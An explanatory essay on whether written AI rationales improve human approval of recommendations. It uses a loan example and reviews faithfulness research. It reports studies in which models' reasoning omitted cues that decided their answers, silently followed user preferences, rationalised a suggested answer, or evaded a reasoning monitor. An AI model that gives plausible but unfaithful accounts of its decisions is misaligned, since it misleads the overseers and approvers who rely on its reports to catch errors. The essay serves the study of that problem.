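# Written Rationales for AI Recommendations: Do They Improve Human Approval or Only Reassure?

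## What an approver sees and what a rationale is supposed to add

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to recommend decisions that a person, the *approver*, must accept or reject before they take effect. Often the system also gives a reason in plain language, the *rationale*. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, an essay on delegating work to AI, Lumbroso (2026) describes how several coding agents ask a person to allow or deny a command when that person can't realistically assess the consequences in the time available, and how these requests increasingly come with a summarised justification. A rationale could help the approver tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It could also just make approval more likely, whether or not the recommendation is right.

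### The loan officer's screen

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess personal loan applications. An applicant asks to borrow over five years, and the loan officer's screen shows "decline" with three sentences of explanation. Debt payments already take 43 per cent of the applicant's monthly income, against a bank limit of 40 per cent. She has held her present job for seven months. Her savings would cover less than two repayments.

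The officer also has the file, with payslips, bank statements and a credit report. He can approve or reject the recommendation. Approving the "decline" means the applicant doesn't get the loan. To find out what the three sentences contribute, experimenters compare this screen with a *recommendation-only* screen, which has the same file and the same "decline" but no reasons.

| | Officer approves the "decline" | Officer rejects the "decline" |
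|---|---|---|
| "Decline" is right | The bank avoids a bad loan | Underreliance: the bank lends to someone who cannot repay |
| "Decline" is wrong | Overreliance: a sound applicant goes without | The officer catches the error and she gets the loan |

*Overreliance* is accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. An officer who approves everything never underrelies but overrelies on every wrong recommendation. An officer who rejects everything has the opposite record, and both can decide without reading the rationale. A higher approval rate therefore doesn't show that a rationale improved decisions, so researchers need measures that distinguish better approvals from more frequent ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between detecting errors and the more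 demanding aim of intervening on wrong outputs while trusting sound ones.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell which row of the table a case belongs in. If the officer approves a recommendation to decline, the bank does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid, so it learns of its mistakes mostly from the loans it made.

### Two questions about the same three sentences

The officer might want to know whether the rationale describes how the model decided, and whether the recommendation is right. A rationale is *faithful* if it describes what drove the model's output, so faithfulness answers only the first question.

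Writers in several fields distinguish justifying a decision from describing how it was reached. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) applies the distinction to credit scoring and reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automatic data processing. A justification can still be bad. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what a record of a decision must preserve, points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that the record omits.

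Suppose the bank's rationale is faithful, meaning that the debt ratio did drive the output and the model would have recommended the loan at 30 per cent. The officer finds in the credit report that the 43 per cent includes a car loan the applicant paid off last month. Without that loan, her ratio is 30 per cent. The rationale accurately described how the model reached a wrong recommendation. Even if the figures were correct, they might not support the recommendation. Her seven months in her present job might follow ten years in the same trade on the same pay, which would make them poor evidence that she will fall behind on payments.

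Suppose the rationale is unfaithful because something else in the file led the model to recommend "decline", and the debt ratio had little to do with it. If the ratio really is 43 per cent and the limit is 40, the officer still has an argument for declining. It can hold regardless of what produced it, and he can check it against the file and the bank's rules.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in models that were on the market in 2025. They took 2,500 synthetic loan applications and made paired versions that differed in one attribute. They then checked whether a model's decision changed and whether its written reasoning cited that attribute as a justification. In one pair, the finances were identical and a single added sentence gave the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and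 approved the other, without citing religion in either case. Its reasoning for the rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a small effect. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason. If religion has no bearing on repayment, at most one of the two recommendations in that pair was right, yet each came with a presentable argument about debt. An officer who saw only one of the two files could have checked the ratio and found it correct, but could not have known that the same ratio had also accompanied the opposite recommendation.

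### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc

The terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" come from research on explaining language-processing systems. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that their colleagues often conflated the two. They credited earlier work for the distinction, but later researchers still take it from them, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does. A rationale can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds, whether or not the model was correct.

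The three sentences on the loan officer's screen are plausible enough that a colleague might have written them. Reading them more closely will not reveal whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires experimenting on the model, for instance by changing the debt ratio and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

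They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will diverge somewhere from what the model computed. It is more workable to ask whether a three-sentence rationale about a loan includes the factors that moved the recommendation and leaves out none that mattered much.

In one of their thought experiments, a system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It actually highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model worked. Better decisions are therefore no evidence that the highlighting is faithful. Nor would faithfulness be evidence of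 better decisions. In the example of the loan with the repaid car debt, a bank that had proved its rationales faithful would still not know whether its officers decide any better with them.

A *post-hoc* explanation is one that the system produces after the output is fixed. A loan officer who decides in the morning and writes up his reasons in the afternoon has written a post-hoc explanation, which may be perfectly accurate but isn't guaranteed to be. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training favours sentences like the ones people write but doesn't tie them to the computation behind the decision, though some may match it anyway.

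Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. In their glossary, the post-hoc explanation of an opaque model comes from a second, approximate model, which is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They reason that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would not be opaque. This is a good reason for suspicion, but an explanation of unknown faithfulness needs testing and may not be false. The suspicion should extend beyond post-hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, and the reasoning that left out religion in the loan experiment was chain-of-thought, the text in which a model works towards an answer.

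### The hope and the worry

An officer who sees only "decline" and has doubts must assess the file from the beginning. The three sentences give him places to look. He can compare the 43 per cent with the credit report and the seven months with the payslips, and find the repaid car loan in a minute or two. He may also notice an omission, such as a guarantor who appears in the file but not in the reasons. Lumbroso argues more specifically that a true account of a decision has a condition under which the decision would have been different, and that stating this condition gives another person something to test. If the bank's system added that it would have recommended the loan at any ratio under 40 per cent, the officer could recompute the ratio and know what the system should have recommended. The stated condition could be made up, but then it can fail this check. Gaube and colleagues likewise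 list explainability among the possible prerequisites for effective oversight.

The worry is that the officer reads the same sentences and checks nothing. Because they are fluent, contain figures and resemble what a careful colleague would write, he may assume the checking is already done. Lumbroso describes this failure as explanation-shaped output "calibrated for approval rather than truth". His example is a coding agent's report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The same sentence could be a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions, and only evidence outside it, such as the changed file, can show which. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Lumbroso argues that an agent judged by approval comes to fit its supervisor's preferences rather than the task. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*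 calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Both accounts can be true of the same rationale. The officer will find the error about the car loan if he opens the credit report. If he stops reading after the third sentence, he can't tell that the 43 per cent is wrong, and he may be surer of the "decline" than he would have been without reasons.

### What the law expects of approvers

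European legislators have relied on this hope. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, available in its current form on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to over-rely on what a machine produces), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require a written rationale, but a rationale is an obvious way to help someone interpret an output. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the rule will eventually apply to the system the loan officer uses. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the start of the high-risk duties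 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product legislation. A private bank whose system is in service before the December date is exempt unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

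Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objected to this approach while the Act was still a proposal. He surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on oversight that most research suggests people cannot provide. People discount accurate algorithmic advice and follow inaccurate advice. Several of the documents propose explanations as a remedy, but in the experiments he cites, explanations did not help people use predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. He also thinks the task is badly conceived, since an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

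Green also concludes from this that oversight policies legitimise systems people cannot oversee. Requiring human oversight reassures the public about a flawed tool and shifts blame from the institution that chose the tool to the person overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. A bank could similarly blame the loan officer who approved an AI recommendation.

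Green wrote about government algorithms, many of them numerical risk scores, and his evidence predates the practice of attaching reasons written by language models. He says that much of his analysis also applies to private settings, and he considers whether better design would help an open empirical question. His charge that the law offers false comfort depends on his charge that people do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors, so it would not hold if approvers who read rationales did catch them reliably. Green would require an agency to produce evidence of this before adopting a system, and would keep the algorithm out of the decision if the evidence fell short.

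## How a written rationale is produced

A bank's system could produce the three sentences on the loan officer's screen in at least four ways, and he couldn't tell which by reading them. A statistical model might score the application and a language model write up the result. A language model might make the recommendation and then explain it. It might instead reason in writing before recommending anything. Or a second language model might explain what the first one did. In each case, the text can fail to match the decision at a different point in the process.

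### From a score to a story

Suppose the recommendation comes from a predictive model that takes the applicant's details as numbers and categories and returns a score. The bank declines anyone whose score passes a cut-off. An attribution method then calculates how much each detail contributed to the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the dominant attribution method. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, and treats the applicant's details as the players.

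A model with only two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It scores risk from 0 to 100, and the bank declines anyone above 33. The applicant has a debt ratio of 43 per cent and seven months in her job. The calculation compares her with a reference applicant who has a ratio of 25 per cent and five years in the job. (In practice SHAP averages over many cases, but one is enough to show the method.)

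| Debt ratio | Time in job | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Five years | 10 |
| 43% | Five years | 30 |
| 25% | Seven months | 14 |
| 43% | Seven months | 42 |

She scores 32 points more than the reference applicant, and the method has to divide those points between the two details. If the debt ratio changes first, it adds 20 points, and the short job then adds 12. If the job changes first, it adds only 4, and the ratio then adds 28. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

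- debt ratio: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (42 − 14) = 24
- time in job: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (42 − 30) = 8

The two values add up to 32, as they always must. With more details there are more orders, and the calculation averages over all of them.

These two numbers leave out how the factors interact. In this model a short job adds three times as much to the score when the applicant also has heavy debt, and the average of 8 hides that. An officer who subtracted 8 from 42 would expect the applicant to score 34 with five years in her job and still be declined. The table shows that she would score 30 and get the loan. Shapley values divide up a score, but they don't give the condition under which the recommendation would have been different, which is what Lumbroso wanted a rationale to state.

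A language model then turns the weights into prose. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) presented an early version built on GPT-4, on the grounds that SHAP can assign weights to dozens or hundreds of details and leaves the reader to make sense of them. In the version that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, the prompt contains a description of the data and of SHAP, the applicant's profile alongside figures for accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the cut-off, and the three details with the largest weights. The model then writes a short letter. One example tells an applicant that the length of the loan counted most against him, and that 48 months is "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. That comparison comes from the profile in the prompt, and SHAP did not use it to calculate the weight.

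For the two-input model, the letter might read "Your high level of debt was the main reason, and your short time in your job also counted against you." Nothing in this letter is false, but it leaves out that one factor weighed three times as much as the other, who the reference applicant was, and that the two factors reinforced each other.

The prose can also contradict the weights. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, and compared each explanation with the SHAP values behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a detail counted for or against the person for 98.6 per cent of details, compared with 71.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The rate at which models put details in the wrong order of importance ranged from about 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to over 27 per cent for the two smallest models.

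In most errors of direction, the rationale gave something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. In the credit data, from 1970s Germany, the predictive model could count a "critical" credit history or the lack of a checking account in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described such cases correctly. The researchers call these errors *plausible falsehoods*. Most readers would find the false version easier to believe than the true one.

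Some of the reasons were made up. For a third of the students in the education data, the three largest weights all pointed towards passing, but the model had assigned them to remedial classes. Two language models from the French company Mistral then presented favourable details as risks, writing for instance "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. Other letters cited a student's poor health, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

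A developer can catch many of these errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each detail from the text. A checker compares them with the SHAP table and sends corrections back to the writer. This makes the story match the table, but *How good is my story?* (2024) acknowledges that matching the predictive model as well depends on the assumption that the table is faithful. It may not be, since different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. The survey also notes that these methods identify which inputs mattered without showing how the model used them.

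### Answer first, reasons second

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there may be no table of weights to check the rationale against. The prompt contains the loan file and a request for a decision with reasons. The model generates its reply a word or part of a word at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. When it starts on the first reason, that text already includes the decision, "decline". A good argument for declining is a natural continuation, and the model can write one from the file alone, just as it could for a decision someone else had made.

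Language models carry information forward from earlier positions in the text, so a later sentence could in principle draw on the computation that produced "decline". But the procedure doesn't ensure that it does.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied this procedure in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* by having models decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. In a single prompt, they asked for a yes or no, a score for how much each field had contributed, and an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer. They explained what a score meant but let the model decide how to set it. When the researchers asked the models how they had set their scores, the models gave accounts that were largely inconsistent with one another.

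The alternative is to use perturbation methods, which rerun the model with a field masked or replaced. Teofili and colleagues found these methods considerably more trustworthy than the models' own scores, but each altered record requires another call to the model. They therefore used the models' explanations to choose which fields to test first. This kept the quality comparable and reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten.

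Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to explain its predictions affects how accurate they are. A bank that switches on rationales may therefore get different recommendations.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation it is supposed to describe. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers asked it to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

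The researchers also traced how the model arrived at 95. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network that is easier to interpret to reproduce the original's activity. Its units, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They then mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

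Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other found the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Neither path carried the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through training that adjusted its internal circuits directly. The written rationale doesn't describe how the model got its answer, but an approver could still use the rationale to check the sum.

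Because the map describes the substitute network, it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers alter features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the map predicts. The feature for "6 plus 9" also becomes active when the model works out a year ending in 5 to complete a certain journal citation. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature takes part in the addition.

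Tracing can establish that a mechanism contributed to an answer and that the model's explanation misdescribed it. Failing to find a mechanism proves much less. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture a small fraction of what the model does. Their method also takes the model's attention to different parts of the text as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to one sentence in a file and not another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most methods of this kind trace the choice of a single word or word fragment, and behaviour over a longer text remains hard to analyse. A recommendation based on a full loan file is a much harder case than a two-digit sum. The addition example shows that a fluent explanation can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, but not how often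 that happens.

### Reasoning first, answer second

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can record an intermediate result and use it later. For example, if it writes that the applicant's ratio is 43 per cent against a limit of 40, that sentence can help lead it to recommend "decline". The rationale shown to the officer may be all or part of this chain of thought.

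The model's input also still includes the loan file. Something in the file can affect which arguments the model writes down, or affect the final answer directly, without appearing in the reasoning. In the pair of applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, the argument about debt may well have helped to produce each decision, but the reasoning left out why that argument went opposite ways in the two cases.

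Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. They told the model that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine, at least not directly, but it gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The trace showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get 0.8. The written working used 0.8 as a step towards the answer without showing where the number came from.

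When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. They then gave it a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, and it reached the correct result whatever answer they suggested. Both pieces of reasoning had the same format, but only the second was a faithful account of the calculation.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before they have written much of their reasoning. The rest of the reasoning is then closer to a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer.

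### Does a model have privileged access to its own reasons?

Following Sarkar, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model's explanation comes from the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. If they are right, the model lacks *privileged access*, meaning access to its own inner states that an outside observer does not have. It is then no better able to explain its recommendation than an outsider who has read the same file and the same answer. People's access is also limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

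Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the claim by comparing a model's own explanations with those of a model from another family. They took a model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict its answer to a similar case. The predictions were more accurate when the predicting models also saw its explanation of the first answer. The researchers then replaced that explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same first answer. Across five families, the models' own explanations closed 30 to 36 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction, and explanations from other families closed 28 to 33 per cent. The models' own explanations closed more of the gap in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

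This is evidence that a model has some advantage in explaining itself, but it also shows that a writer with no access to the model's workings could provide most of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues note that some of the advantage may come from a model having seen its own chain of thought, though the one model family that doesn't produce chains of thought also had a small advantage. A model could also get the same result without inspecting itself. If it gives debt a lot of weight when it decides, it may do so again when it writes an argument.

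*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a classification problem, then asked the models for the weights. The models reported them accurately. Imitating ordinary human explanations would not have produced the right numbers, because the weights were random. However, the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, rather than observing their own decisions as they made them.

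Singh and colleagues are sceptical of stronger claims. In some experiments, researchers insert the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and ask whether the model detects the intrusion. Some Claude models did so with some success. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four openly available models often reported an intrusion in these trials too, which suggests that they were responding to something unusual without being able to tell what it was. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defends a limited form of introspection but concedes that models can misdescribe how they calculate and that some of their apparent introspection is confabulation.

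Part of this dispute is about a higher standard than an approver needs. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model forms representations of its own internal states. The loan officer only needs the reasons on his screen to include what moved the recommendation, however they were produced. On that narrower question, the evidence from Mayne and colleagues is mildly encouraging, but it is an average over thousands of cases, so he can't use it to determine whether the reasons for a particular "decline" are the real ones. Training may help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes this approach, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models need significantly less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model.

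### A second model writes the reasons

If an outsider's explanation is nearly as informative as the model's own, a bank might have a second model write the rationale. The second model would receive the file and the recommendation, perhaps with the first model's chain of thought, and return a few sentences for the officer.

Without the chain of thought, the second model can only justify the result it was given. It may often identify the right factors, since two models that reach the same result may well have relied on similar ones. It is least reliable when the first model relied on something unusual. If a sentence about religion tipped the recommendation, the second model cannot detect this, and its rationale will probably cite a more common factor, such as debt.

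With the chain of thought, the second model has more information, but its summary will still lack whatever the reasoning left out. The summary also has to omit parts of the reasoning. Suppose the first model spent a paragraph on the applicant's guarantor before deciding that the guarantee was too small. A three-sentence summary might mention the debt ratio but not the guarantor, and the officer would miss the best sign that the decision was close.

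Wang, writing about language models used to explain human decisions, calls a similar arrangement a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator. One of Wang's proposed tests would also work here: swap the outcome and see what happens to the explanation. The bank could give the second model the same file with "approve" in place of "decline". If it wrote an equally fluent case for the loan, the officer would have little reason to treat its original three sentences as evidence of how the first model had decided.

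## Testing whether a rationale matches the decision

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a rationale is faithful. They add a cue to the input and see whether the rationale mentions it, damage the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or measure how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a model recommends granting a loan. The bank adds one line to the file, in which a senior colleague says he would decline the loan, and runs the model again. If the recommendation switches to "decline", the new line probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention it rather than discuss only the applicant's debts.

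Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an expert, to difficult reasoning problems. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a larger version, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions for two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A model trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

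Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, and for any one question every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as having influenced the model only if the model switched to that answer. With the five types of hint that consisted of added text, this happened in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

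faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers = 7,161 ÷ 10,276 = 69.7%

The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size said little about its rate. The type of hint mattered a good deal. (The table and the rates above leave out a sixth type, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.)

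| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The top two rows are closest to what a bank's files contain, such as an earlier decision on the same applicant or a manager's opinion.

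These rates depend heavily on how researchers set up and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and perhaps an updated model. A second scoring method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent for the same responses. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. The word "professor" can appear in a chain of thought with no acknowledgement that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

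In a rougher keyword count, an average of about 87.5 per cent of influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6 per cent mentioned it in the final answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may also arise because exam answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. In either case, a bank that shows its officers only the final text could be discarding most of the evidence that a cue influenced the answer.

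### Cues that arrive with the file

In Young's test, most of the hints were sentences added to the question. A loan system is more likely to find an influential detail in a document it has retrieved. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of such a detail matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. The material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw emails and notes that implied it.

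The researchers looked for a statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to tailor its answer, which is stricter than looking for any mention of the preference. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without such a statement:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If a model followed the user's preference in half of its answers and acknowledged this in its reasoning in 40 per cent of those, it would have followed the preference without acknowledging it in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, of all answers. Some answers will agree with the user by coincidence. To limit this, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had not committed to an answer when asked without the cue.

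All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. They silently followed preferences from tool results 3 to 21 percentage points more often than preferences from user messages. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently followed preferences from user messages more often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help.

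Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how far each answer had been tailored. It rated a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, but brought no detectable improvement when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition.

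### Damaging the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a large Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One of their problems stated that 30 per cent of all Huhulians own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then replaced the second step with one that gave the figure as 20 per cent and let the model continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. The answer changed with the reasoning, so the model was using the written reasoning.

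Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest probably played no part. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, whereas reasoning raised its algebra score from 28 to 43 per cent. They suggest that a model may rely on its reasoning most when it can't solve the problem without it. If so, a model that can classify a routine loan application without reasoning may write reasons that have no effect on the result.

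Two further checks ruled out other explanations for why a chain of thought improves accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this kind of test to challenge the planted-cue results. They worked mainly with three small models, whose chains of thought failed the planted-cue test at least 80 per cent of the time. When they replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it never mentioned the cue.

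They then measured how much of a hint's effect on the answer came through the written reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer.

- Direct effect: *p*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect: *p*(question without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(question without hint, original reasoning)

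The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model is given a chain of thought but not the hint. The model wrote this chain of thought while the hint was present, but the text doesn't mention the hint. If the text raises the probability from 10 to 35 per cent, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was above zero for all three models on every task.

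Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text must leave out part of a large computation. As further evidence, they sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50 per cent. With less conspicuous hints, more attempts made little difference. But a 13 per cent chance on each of 16 independent attempts would be enough to produce the 90 per cent figure, and the loan officer sees only one rationale. Their automated judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall. They reran the tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

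Their results show that a chain of thought can pass this second test and still leave out the deciding factor. In the cosine calculation described earlier, changing the 0.8 would probably have changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's result, but its working did not show that it had taken the number from the suggested answer. If an officer's rationale omits the applicant's religion, the officer has the same problem whether researchers call the omission unfaithful or incomplete.

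### Predicting the model's answers to similar cases

If the debt ratio really drove a "decline", someone who knows this should be better at predicting what the model will recommend for a similar applicant with less debt. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues used a test based on simulatability to compare models' own explanations with those of outsiders.

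The test needs similar cases, which are hard to invent. If researchers change one detail at a time, they miss how details combine. If they insert random words or let a model rewrite the case freely, the resulting patient may be medically implausible. A case that is too different tests something other than whether the rationale matches the decision. For example, a model's output might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether the model will rate a pea and a dollar bill as equal in weight, an observer also needs to know its estimate for the dollar bill.

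Mayne and colleagues therefore used real cases from seven public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They grouped numbers into ranges and turned each row into a short description. For each case, they selected others from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, making sure the selection included both possible outcomes. This gave 7,000 pairs.

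For each pair, the model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, then

simulatability gain = *A*(with explanation) − *A*(without explanation)

normalised simulatability gain = [*A*(with) − *A*(without)] ÷ [1 − *A*(without)]

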